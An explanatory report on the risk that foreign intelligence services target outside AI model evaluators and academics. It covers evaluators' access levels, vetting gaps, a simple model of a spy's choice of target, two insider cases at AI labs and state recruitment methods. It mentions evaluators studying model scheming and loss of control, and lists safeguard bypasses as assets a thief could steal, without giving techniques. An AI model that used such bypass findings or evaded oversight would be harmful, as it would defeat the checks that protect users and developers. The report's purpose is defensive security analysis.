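# Personnel Vetting and Foreign-Intelligence Targeting of AI Evaluators and Academics

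## Outside evaluators, their access and what could be stolen

Third-party evaluators are organisations and individuals outside the companies that develop artificial intelligence who test AI models or examine how safely a developer works. They focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Before a company releases such a model, and sometimes afterwards, evaluators try to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives the people it works for, and whether its safeguards withstand a determined attack. This work often requires early versions of a model, versions without safeguards, and internal documents, none of which the public gets. A foreign intelligence service might want the same things. Whether it would target evaluators to get them depends partly on who the evaluators are, what they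 have access to, and what anyone knows about them before granting that access.

### Who the evaluators are

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, divides outside evaluation into three functions. In confirmation, evaluators check the developer's own tests, for instance by re-running those whose results fell close to a danger threshold. In robustness work, they use their own methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards. In supplementation, they provide expertise the developer lacks, such as a biologist's judgement of which laboratory steps are hard. The material an evaluator holds depends on the task, since reviewing methods involves collecting documents, while attacking safeguards produces a list of ways to break them.

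The best-known nonprofit in the field is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, works on keeping AI systems under control even if they have goals of their own. SecureBio tests for biological risks. Narrower specialists include Apollo Research, which looks for scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend), and Irregular, a company that tests hacking ability. Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. University groups develop many of the attack and measurement methods that other evaluators use, though most of these groups work with public products or openly released models. Individual contractors, often experts in chemistry, biology or security, sell their time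 to developers. Large consultancies have recently entered the field as well. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would pay Accenture to place evaluators inside the company.

A single release can involve many of these groups. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed nine testers for OpenAI's GPT-5, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, both government institutes and Irregular (under its earlier name, Pattern Labs). Google DeepMind also paid outside testers but did not name them.

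The specialist organisations are small, while the largest developers employ thousands of people. In November 2026 METR listed 25 technical and seven operations staff on its website, besides its leadership and policy staff. It has run pilot risk assessments with five of the largest developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A few dozen people have therefore handled confidential material from most of the leading Western developers, and many of their names are online.

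### Three levels of access

Researchers classify access to a model by how much of its inner workings an outsider can see. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model prompts and reads its responses. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access exposes the model's internal computations, including activations (the intermediate values the network computes) and gradients (measures of how changing each parameter would change the result). The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, are the most sensitive part, because anyone who copies them can run the model without going through its owner.

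*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) builds these terms into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which also specify what the developer tells the evaluator and how long the access lasts. Each level includes everything in the one before. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, adopts these levels and matches types of access to types of loss. The table draws on both papers.

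| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | What a thief could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Query an unreleased model and earlier versions of it, including one without safety training; read its reasoning; switch filters off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, design of filters and refusal logic | Outputs of unreleased models, test transcripts, working ways round the safeguards |
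| AL2, grey-box | Retrain the model on chosen data; see word probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Tool configurations, detailed test methods | Clues to the model's size and design, retraining recipes that bring out harmful behaviour, weak points in filters |
| AL3, white-box | Read and alter internal computations; inspect the filters directly | Make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, staff access rules | Training know-how, knowledge of internal security, and in some arrangements the weights |

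The label AL1 can mislead because it sounds harmless but covers "helpful-only" models, which have had no training to refuse dangerous requests. Until the login stops working, someone who steals an AL1 login can question an unreleased model that will answer nearly anything. Authors also define the levels differently. Charnock and colleagues put the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering) at AL1, while Hurel and colleagues put it at AL2.

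A more important difference is that Hurel and colleagues include full access to the weights in AL3. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer white-box tools through a programming interface, which lets evaluators study the model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A compromised evaluator could still try to reconstruct parts of the model from what the interface returns, but that is much harder than copying a file.

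### What each asset is worth

Model weights are the obvious target for theft, and one leak followed from sharing them with outsiders. In early 2023 Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved external researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak required no espionage, because Meta had handed over the files themselves, and it had no technical means of taking them back. Developers of closed models, which keep their weights private, have generally avoided this by giving evaluators access through an interface.

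Outputs also have value because a competitor can train a new model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues describe that case as involving heavy use of OpenAI's programming interface, so an imitator hardly needs an evaluator's account to copy a model already on sale. The account is more useful for copying models that are not on sale, or for collecting outputs in large volumes. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind and xAI gave evaluators higher query limits than ordinary customers.

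Test transcripts and vulnerability findings probably lose value fastest, since a developer can fix a weakness once it learns of the problem. Until the weakness is fixed, they are useful to anyone with access to the public product. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes details of how their safeguards work and lists of known vulnerabilities, so that the institutes could look for more. An attacker with a copy of that material could skip much of the search.

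Transcript storage is a less obvious problem. Anthropic has outside evaluators use settings under which it keeps no record of their queries, and Google DeepMind reported a similar practice. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should likewise leave evaluators' test data alone unless the evaluators agree. These practices protect the evaluators' independence and their unpublished tests, but they also mean that the fullest record of a test may be on the evaluator's own computers, and that the developer is less likely to notice odd behaviour from an evaluator's account. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions as a defence against model theft, which directly conflicts with the no-retention rule.

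A thief can also take knowledge of how a company prepares its data, trains its models and monitors its own systems, and of which employees have access to what. Some of this can be carried in memory. The US indictment of a former Google employee for economic espionage concerned similar material, about the hardware and software behind the company's AI data centres. For an evaluator, the equivalent would be internal test reports or the rules governing staff access, both of which belong to AL3.

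Hurel and colleagues rated the risk of each type of loss from each type of access as low, medium or high. They rated querying a model as high risk for bypassing safeguards and medium for theft of the model. They rated reading the model's internals as high risk for theft, and judged permission to alter them the most dangerous type of access overall because it allows sabotage. They rated test data and results as high risk for accidental exposure. The ratings, which they call indicative, are based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts in a project that Google supported. Most of the real cases they cite come from outside AI evaluation, and these cases are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it does.

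### How much access evaluators get

For most evaluators, the upper rows of the table matter far more than the last. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same public access as any customer. They "rarely — if ever" saw training data, model internals or chains of thought, or even basic documentation of how a developer had trained a model. Outside the government institutes' work, the deepest access known to its authors consisted of testing through an interface, some confidential documents, chains of thought, helpful-only models, one staff interview and private assurances from the company on specific points. Several of its authors work at METR and Apollo Research, so they knew the arrangements at first hand, but they also had an interest in wider access.

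Other surveys from the same winter had similar findings. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI gave its GPT-5 testers at most an interface with the filters off or a helpful-only model, for two to three weeks. Google DeepMind allowed up to five weeks and xAI more than five. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

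Access then widened quickly for a few organisations. Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). The companies also shared non-public information, including how they used the models internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this access "unprecedented". In July, Apollo Research compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with pre-release versions of the model (Apollo Research, *Scheming research* page).

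The largest step came in the autumn, when developers began admitting evaluators to their offices. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors a month later, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

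Embedding does not fit neatly on the AL scale, because an embedded evaluator can read a company's internal documents and talk to its engineers without ever having access to the weights. That may be more useful than white-box access to a single model for a spy interested in plans, methods and security arrangements. So the January finding still describes most evaluators, but no longer describes the few an intelligence service would most want to reach.

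### Insider threat and vetting

An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages. Some insiders act willingly, for money, out of conviction or out of resentment. Others act under coercion, for example because an official has threatened their family. Unwitting insiders mean no harm but may open a malicious attachment or tell a friendly stranger at a conference too much. Evaluators' ordinary work carries a similar risk, because people who review several companies can carry know-how from one to another without meaning to, as Charnock and colleagues note.

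Hurel and colleagues use a coarser division, between deliberate exploitation and unintentional compromise. A coerced evaluator fits neither category well, because they act deliberately but unwillingly, and might report the first approach if there were somebody safe to tell. Impersonation is a separate case. A thief with an evaluator's stolen password is an outsider, but the developer's systems treat the thief as the evaluator, and background checks on the real evaluator do nothing to prevent this.

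Personnel vetting means checking a person's identity, history, finances and foreign ties before and during their access to sensitive material. It can fail because nobody makes the check or because the check was designed to find something else, and these two failures are easy to confuse.

Evaluators' conflict-of-interest rules show how this second failure could arise. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies and discloses any conflicts it cannot remove. These are sensible rules against evaluators going easy on a developer, but they would not identify an evaluator who has no financial conflicts but whom a foreign government could pressure through an imprisoned brother. A criminal-records search could also miss someone a foreign service has just begun to pressure, because that person may well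 have no past convictions.

Published guidance gives little detail on what a better check would contain. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to show "security readiness" before they receive privileged access, meaning data-handling protocols, confidentiality agreements and access controls. An organisation can have all of these and still know very little about its staff. Hurel and colleagues list "security screening of personnel" among their defences against model theft and make developers and evaluators jointly responsible for it, but do not specify what the screening should look for. A developer could therefore confirm that an evaluator screens its staff without learning whether the screening covers foreign pressure.

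## Would a spy choose the evaluator or the lab?

If evaluators screen their staff less closely than labs do, those staff may be easier to recruit. But a foreign intelligence service would still have little reason to recruit them unless they had access to something useful.

### A simple model of the choice

One way to compare routes to a secret is to estimate, for each of them,

p × V − c

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V is the value of what it reaches and c is the cost. The cost includes officers' time and payments to the source. It also includes the consequences of being caught, weighted by their likelihood: a lost agent, expelled diplomats, sanctions, and a target that will be on its guard next time.

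Weak screening raises p but does not change V. It may also lower c, since an organisation without security staff is less likely to notice an approach.

Suppose that both routes take the same resources and carry the same risk, and that an evaluator is five times as likely to be compromised as a lab employee. The evaluator is then the better target only if the evaluator's material is worth more than a fifth of the employee's. In an example with invented numbers, an employee with a 1% chance of being compromised and material worth 100 has an expected value of 1. An evaluator with a 5% chance and material worth 10 has an expected value of 0.5, so the spy would choose the employee. If the evaluator's material were worth 30, the expected value would be 1.5 and the spy would choose the evaluator.

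For most evaluators V is low, because their black-box access is little better than a paying customer's. Even a login to an unreleased model loses much of its value on release day. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, and that these periods have since shortened. They also expect that companies may become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, which would make those models more attractive to thieves. An evaluator's login to such a model would stay valuable for longer.

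The formula does not account for how many officers a service has. A service with enough officers can pursue every route for which the result is positive. It needs to rank targets only when it is short of people, so it may still approach an evaluator who is the second-best target. V also includes the evaluator's usefulness for reaching the lab, as well as the material the evaluator holds. For example, a lab engineer is more likely to open a malicious file if it comes from an evaluator's real email account.

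Outsiders have little information for estimating p. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report how they vet staff, how many security violations they record and how many people have each level of access. They recommend sending this information to regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could use it as a guide. That precaution is sensible, but it means the reports would not help outsiders estimate p.

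### How much ten evaluators add

The numbers in this example are also invented. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, each with a 0.05% chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance that none of them is compromised that year is 0.9995 to the power of 1,000, or 60.6%, so the chance of at least one compromise is 39.4%.

Suppose the lab also uses ten evaluators, each five times as vulnerable, with a 0.25% chance of being compromised in a year. The chance that none of the ten is compromised is 97.5%. Multiplying that by the earlier chance of no compromise gives 59.1%, so the chance of at least one compromise rises to 40.9%.

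The increase is only 1.5 percentage points because there are a hundred lab employees for every evaluator. The ten evaluators would have to be a hundred times as vulnerable as lab staff, instead of the assumed five times, to account for as much risk as the whole lab. If everyone's risk is ten times lower, the totals fall to 4.9% without the evaluators and 5.1% with them, but the evaluators' share of the risk stays about the same.

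The calculation assumes that everyone has access to the same material and that compromising one person doesn't affect the chance of compromising another. Both assumptions are unrealistic, and dropping them changes the result a good deal.

| Assumption | Lab staff alone | With ten evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access, independent risks | 39.4% | 40.9% |
| Evaluators cannot reach what the spy wants | 39.4% | 39.4% |
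| Only 50 lab staff can reach it, and so can all ten evaluators | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Equal access, plus a 5% yearly chance of one breach that exposes all ten evaluators | 39.4% | 43.8% |

The second row represents an evaluator with a black-box login when the spy wants the weights. The third is closer to an embedded evaluator who reads restricted internal documents. In that row, the ten evaluators double the risk, even though they are no more vulnerable than before. The last row accounts for the possibility that a small organisation may keep everything in one file store under one administrator. Labs also have shared systems, so a fuller calculation would add a similar term for them.

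The independence assumption also fails because spies choose their targets. A person's yearly chance of compromise jumps once an intelligence service decides that they are worth the effort. An evaluator's risk may therefore be low only while their access is limited, and both are likely to rise if the evaluator moves from a black-box login to a desk inside the lab.

### How the labs protect themselves

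Evaluators might be softer targets than lab staff, but that depends on how well the labs are protected. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a November 2026 *Financial Times* report on the labs' defences, which cited people familiar with the companies' plans. OpenAI has hired from the CIA. It closes off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and it keeps private meeting rooms in a separate area from public ones, with different access rules. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the National Security Agency sits on its board. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

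Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. The company told the newspaper that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In its stock-market filing, it warns of applicants with false identities and of state-backed actors and competitors who might pressure people after they join.

These accounts come from the companies and unnamed people close to them, and they don't show how well the measures work. Still, they suggest that the largest labs now treat their own employees as a possible route for espionage and pay specialists to monitor it. An evaluator embedded at a lab is presumably covered by the same measures, unlike one who works from home on a personal laptop.

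### Two insider cases

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to trial evidence recounted in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded an AI company in China. In late 2023, Ding applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai city government and wrote of helping China achieve internationally competitive computing power.

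In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those counts because the evidence for this was insufficient. The theft convictions stand. At an earlier hearing, according to Courthouse News, Chhabria said it was "too great a leap" to infer what Ding had intended in the spring from Ding's dealings with Chinese state bodies the following November.

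Miller (2026) reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, with two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and on four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. The sanctions are a government decision and do not restore the espionage verdict. Prosecutors have proved a theft but not an intention to help the Chinese state. In Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), Ding's lawyer says that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files.

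The OpenAI case is at a much earlier stage, and nearly everything known about it is alleged. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. Around 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Its contents were encrypted. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, of planting the device about two days earlier. Alfozan was not authorised to attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

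Alfozan is charged only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, but prosecutors have raised the possibility in court that he was working for a foreign state. According to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), they allege that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. In their filing, prosecutors say he may have wanted to help a foreign government, improve his own business prospects, or both.

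The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official booked flights to Riyadh for Alfozan and his family, and that the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay the entire bail. Alfozan's lawyer says the accusations are "wholly out of character", according to Forlini (2026), *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*.

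Judge Alex Tse initially kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk, but granted release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post. The defence argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence for the foreign-agent theory. The prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). As of late November, Saudi involvement was suspected, but prosecutors had filed no charge based on it.

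American prosecutors do bring charges of state involvement when they believe they can prove it. In *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, the US Department of Justice charged two Twitter employees in 2019 with acting as Saudi agents. In the indictment, prosecutors accused them of giving Saudi officials non-public information about users, including dissidents.

All of these people worked for the company whose secrets were at stake. Ding spent about a year copying files that an outsider with a model login could not have opened. The alleged bugging depended on physical access to the building, which an embedded evaluator also has, at least in part. The cases are some evidence that employee-like access makes a person useful to a thief.

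The known cases are weaker evidence that spies ignore evaluators, because the public hears only of people who get caught. OpenAI had security cameras and staff who could examine the recording device, while a nonprofit of 30 people may have neither. Clumsy insiders are also easier to catch than competent ones. Uren (2026), in *OpenAI's Kazoo-Grade Spying Incident*, calls the alleged attempt "almost comically amateur" and notes that the recorder was a circuit board that sells for $13.90. A professional service would probably do better, and its successes would not appear in court records.

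### Do harder labs push spies towards evaluators?

As AI labs add turnstiles and hire former intelligence officers, a foreign service seeking their secrets might turn to the small organisations that work with them. Criminologists describe a similar effect, called displacement, in which a burglar who finds a new lock on one house may try the house next door.

The formula gives this argument some support. If an evaluator is five times as easy to compromise as a lab employee and costs are equal, the evaluator is the better target when their material is worth more than a fifth of the employee's. If the lab halves its staff's vulnerability, the evaluator becomes ten times as easy to compromise, and the threshold falls to a tenth. An evaluator whose material is worth 15% of the employee's would then become the better target, even though nothing about the evaluator had changed. Better security at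 the lab would also raise c there, making the evaluator more attractive by comparison. A few evaluators have also gained much deeper access, which has raised V for them while labs have been tightening their own security.

However, a spy would still not choose an evaluator whose material is worth 5% of the employee's over the lab. A spy deterred by the lab's defences will look for the next-best option, which could be another lab, a supplier, a large number of ordinary customer accounts used for distillation, or a job offer. If prosecutors are right, the Saudi royal's approaches to Alfozan were recruitment attempts of a kind that companies make every day. Some security measures also cover evaluators. METR's team at Anthropic works on company equipment, which gives Anthropic some control over how its documents leave the building.

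Displacement could cancel out the benefit of better security at the lab, especially if few lab staff can reach the material. In the example with equal access, halving the lab staff's risk cuts the combined chance of a compromise from 40.9% to 24.0%. Each evaluator's yearly risk would have to rise about elevenfold, from 0.25% to 2.7%, to cancel that gain. But if only 50 lab staff can reach the material, a rise of one half, to about 0.375%, would be enough. A lab that lets evaluators see its most restricted material therefore has good reason to help protect them when it improves its own defences. Displacement is a much smaller worry for a lab that offers only black-box access.

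Direct evidence of such a shift is hard to find in recent public cases and testimony. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (Defense One, 2026) reports testimony that several former officials gave to the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that counterintelligence has to cover a broader range of targets, especially private companies. Both described spies extending their interest from government to business. Cilluffo explained this by the value of the target (V), since companies now hold valuable secrets too. He did not argue that government had become too difficult a target, which is what displacement would mean.

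H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, told the committee that counterintelligence "has lagged way behind". He blamed the shift to counterterrorism after September 2001, which drew resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms. Defense One also reports that the White House has told security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum technology. The witnesses were arguing for more resources, and the reported testimony includes no figures. But if McMaster is right, the labs may still be easy enough targets that a foreign service has little need to go after evaluators.

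Neither the testimony that Defense One reports nor the two court cases describe a spy who gave up on a lab and turned to one of its evaluators. This would be hard to recognise even if an evaluator caught the spy. Investigators would have to know that the same intelligence service had already tried the lab and had gone elsewhere because of the lab's defences.

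## How states approach academic and nonprofit researchers

Courts, security agencies and security companies have described many approaches to university researchers and think tank staff. Some AI evaluators are university researchers themselves, and others also publish papers, speak at conferences, take on paid side projects and get emails from strangers who have read their work. An approach that works on a physicist or a foreign policy analyst could therefore work, with small changes, on someone who tests AI models.

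The evidence for these approaches varies in strength. A conviction means that a court found the facts proved or the defendant admitted them, though the offence is often less serious than spying. A charge is what prosecutors believe they can prove. The agencies that issue official warnings have access to secret intelligence, but they seldom name cases and want readers to be careful. Security companies publish reports with technical detail, but they also sell protection against the attacks they describe.

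| Approach | Strongest public evidence about researchers | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fake recruiter or consultancy | A joint bulletin from five countries' security services | Official warning |
| Talent recruitment programme | Two American professors who hid Chinese contracts | Conviction, for false statements and fraud, not spying |
| Research collaboration or funded visit | One professor's account of a student's requests; fines on universities for undisclosed foreign funding | Official warning |
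| Pressure through family or immigration status | A student in Boston who threatened a fellow student and her family in China | Conviction, for stalking and threats, with no proven state role |
| Targeted phishing email | An indictment of nine hackers working for an Iranian institute; company reports on Chinese groups | Charge; vendor report |

### Fake recruiters and consultancies

On 3 June 2026 the security services of the Five Eyes countries (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that Chinese intelligence officers were posing as online recruiters. MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026) is the British notice of the warning, and the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* gives the text.

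Officers of China's military intelligence services, or people working for them, pose as staff of a consultancy, think tank or recruitment firm that claims to be outside China. They begin by advertising for foreign policy or defence analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, and rank applicants by their likely access to sensitive information. Any interview takes place online, and the interviewer may ask about contacts in government. The candidate then writes a trial report on a harmless-sounding subject such as international trade.

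The recruiter explains only later that the client needs more privileged information. Around this time the conversation usually moves to an encrypted messaging app. The writer earns between a few hundred and several thousand dollars per report, and the recruiter offers more for more sensitive material. The money may arrive through PayPal or in cryptocurrency, often from the account of someone the writer has never met. The gradual start probably helps the recruiter, because by the time a request is plainly improper, the writer has an income to lose and past payments that would be awkward to explain.

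The agencies consider academics and think tank employees at risk because they may have indirect access to government information. Canada's intelligence service adds that foreign services also recruit in the private and academic sectors and try to recruit the friends and relatives of people in sensitive jobs. These services may invite a target abroad to meet "clients" who are actually intelligence officers. Some recruiters never reveal who they work for, so that the recruit can plausibly deny knowing.

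According to the bulletin, such cases have led to prosecutions, job losses and withdrawn security clearances, but the agencies give no names or numbers. Beijing has called such claims "pure fabrication and malicious slander", according to Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026). NZSIS's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* notes that New Zealand's service first warned publicly about the method in 2024.

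People who received such messages give similar accounts. In *Beijing's agents tried to recruit me on LinkedIn*, Armstrong recalls being offered $1,500 to $3,000 for a six-to-ten-page paper while working at a foreign policy think tank. In January 2026, a man calling himself Keven Lee contacted a former State Department official, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese spies targeted former State official for Venezuela research* (2026). Researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, had already linked Lee's supposed firm to a network of fake companies that they judged likely to be tied to China. The network sought Americans with policy research experience, especially at think tanks or in government.

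Reporters at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) received two such approaches after they published an investigation of China's repression of dissidents abroad. ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* describes a "William Harrison" of Singapore who offered $300 an article. When he moved the conversation to WhatsApp, his profile showed a Hong Kong phone number and a different, Chinese name. A second "consultant" sent a link to a document that supposedly needed expert comments. The link resembled ones that Chinese state-backed hackers had used to break into other people's files, so fake consultants can be seeking passwords as well as reports.

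Sending these messages takes very little effort. Luke de Pulford, who runs the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China, a network of legislators, says in *How Chinese spies seek state secrets with LinkedIn 'headhunters'* that the recruiters send tens of thousands of them and need only one or two replies. In the earlier formula, c is close to zero, so an attempt can be worthwhile even with a small p and a modest V. An evaluator with a black-box login could easily be worth messaging on LinkedIn, even if they are not worth a month of an intelligence officer's time.

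A related method uses expert networks, companies that connect specialists with clients who pay for their knowledge. Most of this is ordinary business, but the client often stays hidden. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) warned universities in August 2025 that this secrecy suits foreign intelligence services. NCSC's *Safeguarding Academia* reports that in fiscal year 2023 some of these companies offered paid consultations to employees of defence contractors that handle classified work. The subjects included missiles, fighter aircraft and cybersecurity. Some companies sent questions that no employee could answer without revealing sensitive or export-controlled information. In another case, a South Korean consulting firm that was a front for the Chinese military offered American semiconductor experts upwards of $300 an hour to work for unnamed clients.

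All of these warnings concern defence, foreign policy or hardware, and none mentions people who test AI models. But the approach would be well suited to targeting them, especially freelance biologists and security testers who already sell their time to AI developers. A client could begin by asking how companies test models for biological risks, which a tester could answer quite well from public documents. The client might then ask which tests an unreleased model had nearly failed.

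### Talent recruitment programmes

A talent recruitment programme is a state scheme that pays or otherwise rewards researchers abroad for bringing their knowledge or work to that country. Joining one is not in itself a crime under US law. NCSC lists artificial intelligence among the fields in which China tries to recruit American experts.

These offers are usually open and can be generous. A government-backed centre in China offered an expert on manufacturing materials at a US government laboratory subsidised housing, free schooling for the family and $550,000 a year for research. An academic who accepts signs a contract with a host institution, often while keeping a job in their home country. The contract may require the researcher to publish, train students or spend part of the year in China. Problems arise when the researcher hides the contract from an employer or funder.

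James Patrick Lewis, a tenured physicist at West Virginia University, signed a contract under China's Thousand Talents Plan in July 2017. It promised a living subsidy of about $143,000, a research subsidy of about $573,000 and a salary of about $86,000. In return, Lewis was to work in China for at least nine months a year for three years. He told his university that he needed the autumn of 2018 off to look after a newborn child, then spent all but three weeks of the semester in China on full pay from West Virginia. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to defrauding a federally funded programme of $20,189.

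Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, had a larger contract that entitled him to as much as $50,000 a month, up to $150,000 in living expenses and about $1.5 million for joint research at Wuhan University of Technology. US agencies, including the Defense Department, were funding his Harvard research group at the time. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to federal authorities about the Chinese affiliation and failing to report income from it. The judge sentenced him to the two days he had already served, six months of home confinement, a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution.

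These convictions prove concealment, but in NCSC's account of the two cases, neither man was convicted of passing on secrets. The cases are solid evidence that Chinese institutions pay prominent academics well and that some academics lie about it, but much weaker evidence that the payments bought stolen research. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, applied to a Shanghai talent programme only after copying the company's files.

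Prosecution would not stop experts from taking their knowledge abroad, as Lieber later did. In April 2025, after serving his sentence, he took a full-time post at a graduate school of Tsinghua University in Shenzhen. NCSC treats this as talent poaching, and argues that a leading expert can be more valuable to a foreign state than the technology itself. An evaluator who has seen how several developers test their models could also take a well-paid job abroad. A confidentiality agreement would still forbid disclosing confidential documents, but a developer would find it hard to prove that the evaluator's advice to a new employer came from them.

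The American cases also depended on rules that may not apply to a nonprofit. Universities with federal grants have to ask about foreign contracts, and researchers who lie about them risk prosecution. An evaluator funded by private donations may have no comparable duty to a government, though the organisation or a developer could require disclosure in its own contracts.

### Collaborations, visits and students

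Researchers depend on contact with strangers, which gives a foreign intelligence service many plausible reasons to write to them. NCSC lists unsolicited requests for papers, peer reviews and conference talks, and offers of grants or equipment. Nearly all such requests are innocent. The warning signs come later, when a contact asks for things outside the agreed project, suggests moving to private channels or knows a surprising amount about the researcher's unpublished work.

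An aerospace engineering professor in Michigan agreed to supervise a Chinese student who expressed interest in his research. She claimed to be affiliated with a civilian institution but was associated with a college for military officers. The professor later said that she had pressed him for sensitive information and seemed to want it for military satellites. NCSC mentions no charge against her and does not establish whether she was acting on orders.

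Some approaches are much cruder. In 2023 a person from a country under US sanctions emailed an academic who also did classified contract work and proposed collaborating on advanced missile technology. The sender claimed to have worked with American academics on hypersonic weapons, but also claimed to be an expert in an unrelated field.

A collaboration that begins honestly can also do harm. A professor at an American university shared genetic data with Chinese researchers, and China's Ministry of Public Security later used it to profile and track Uighurs. An evaluator who sends a co-author an unpublished method for bypassing a model's safeguards takes a similar risk, because the evaluator cannot control who else sees it.

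Three American universities paid fines ranging from about $300,000 to just over $700,000 in 2024 because researchers on federal grants had undisclosed foreign funding, in one case from the Chinese technology company Huawei. The fines show that universities can miss their own scientists' foreign funding, but they do not establish that anyone stole anything. NCSC also notes that lead researchers generally do not have to name everyone who will work on a project, even though those people may have the same access.

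Funded visits also give intelligence officers a chance to access the traveller's laptop and phone. NCSC advises researchers to clear both devices of sensitive material before travelling and never to leave them unattended. Officers can also use a visit for elicitation, which means collecting information through what seems to be friendly conversation. For example, an officer might make a slightly wrong claim about how a developer's filters work and wait for the visiting expert to correct it. The expert might go home without realising that the officer was collecting information.

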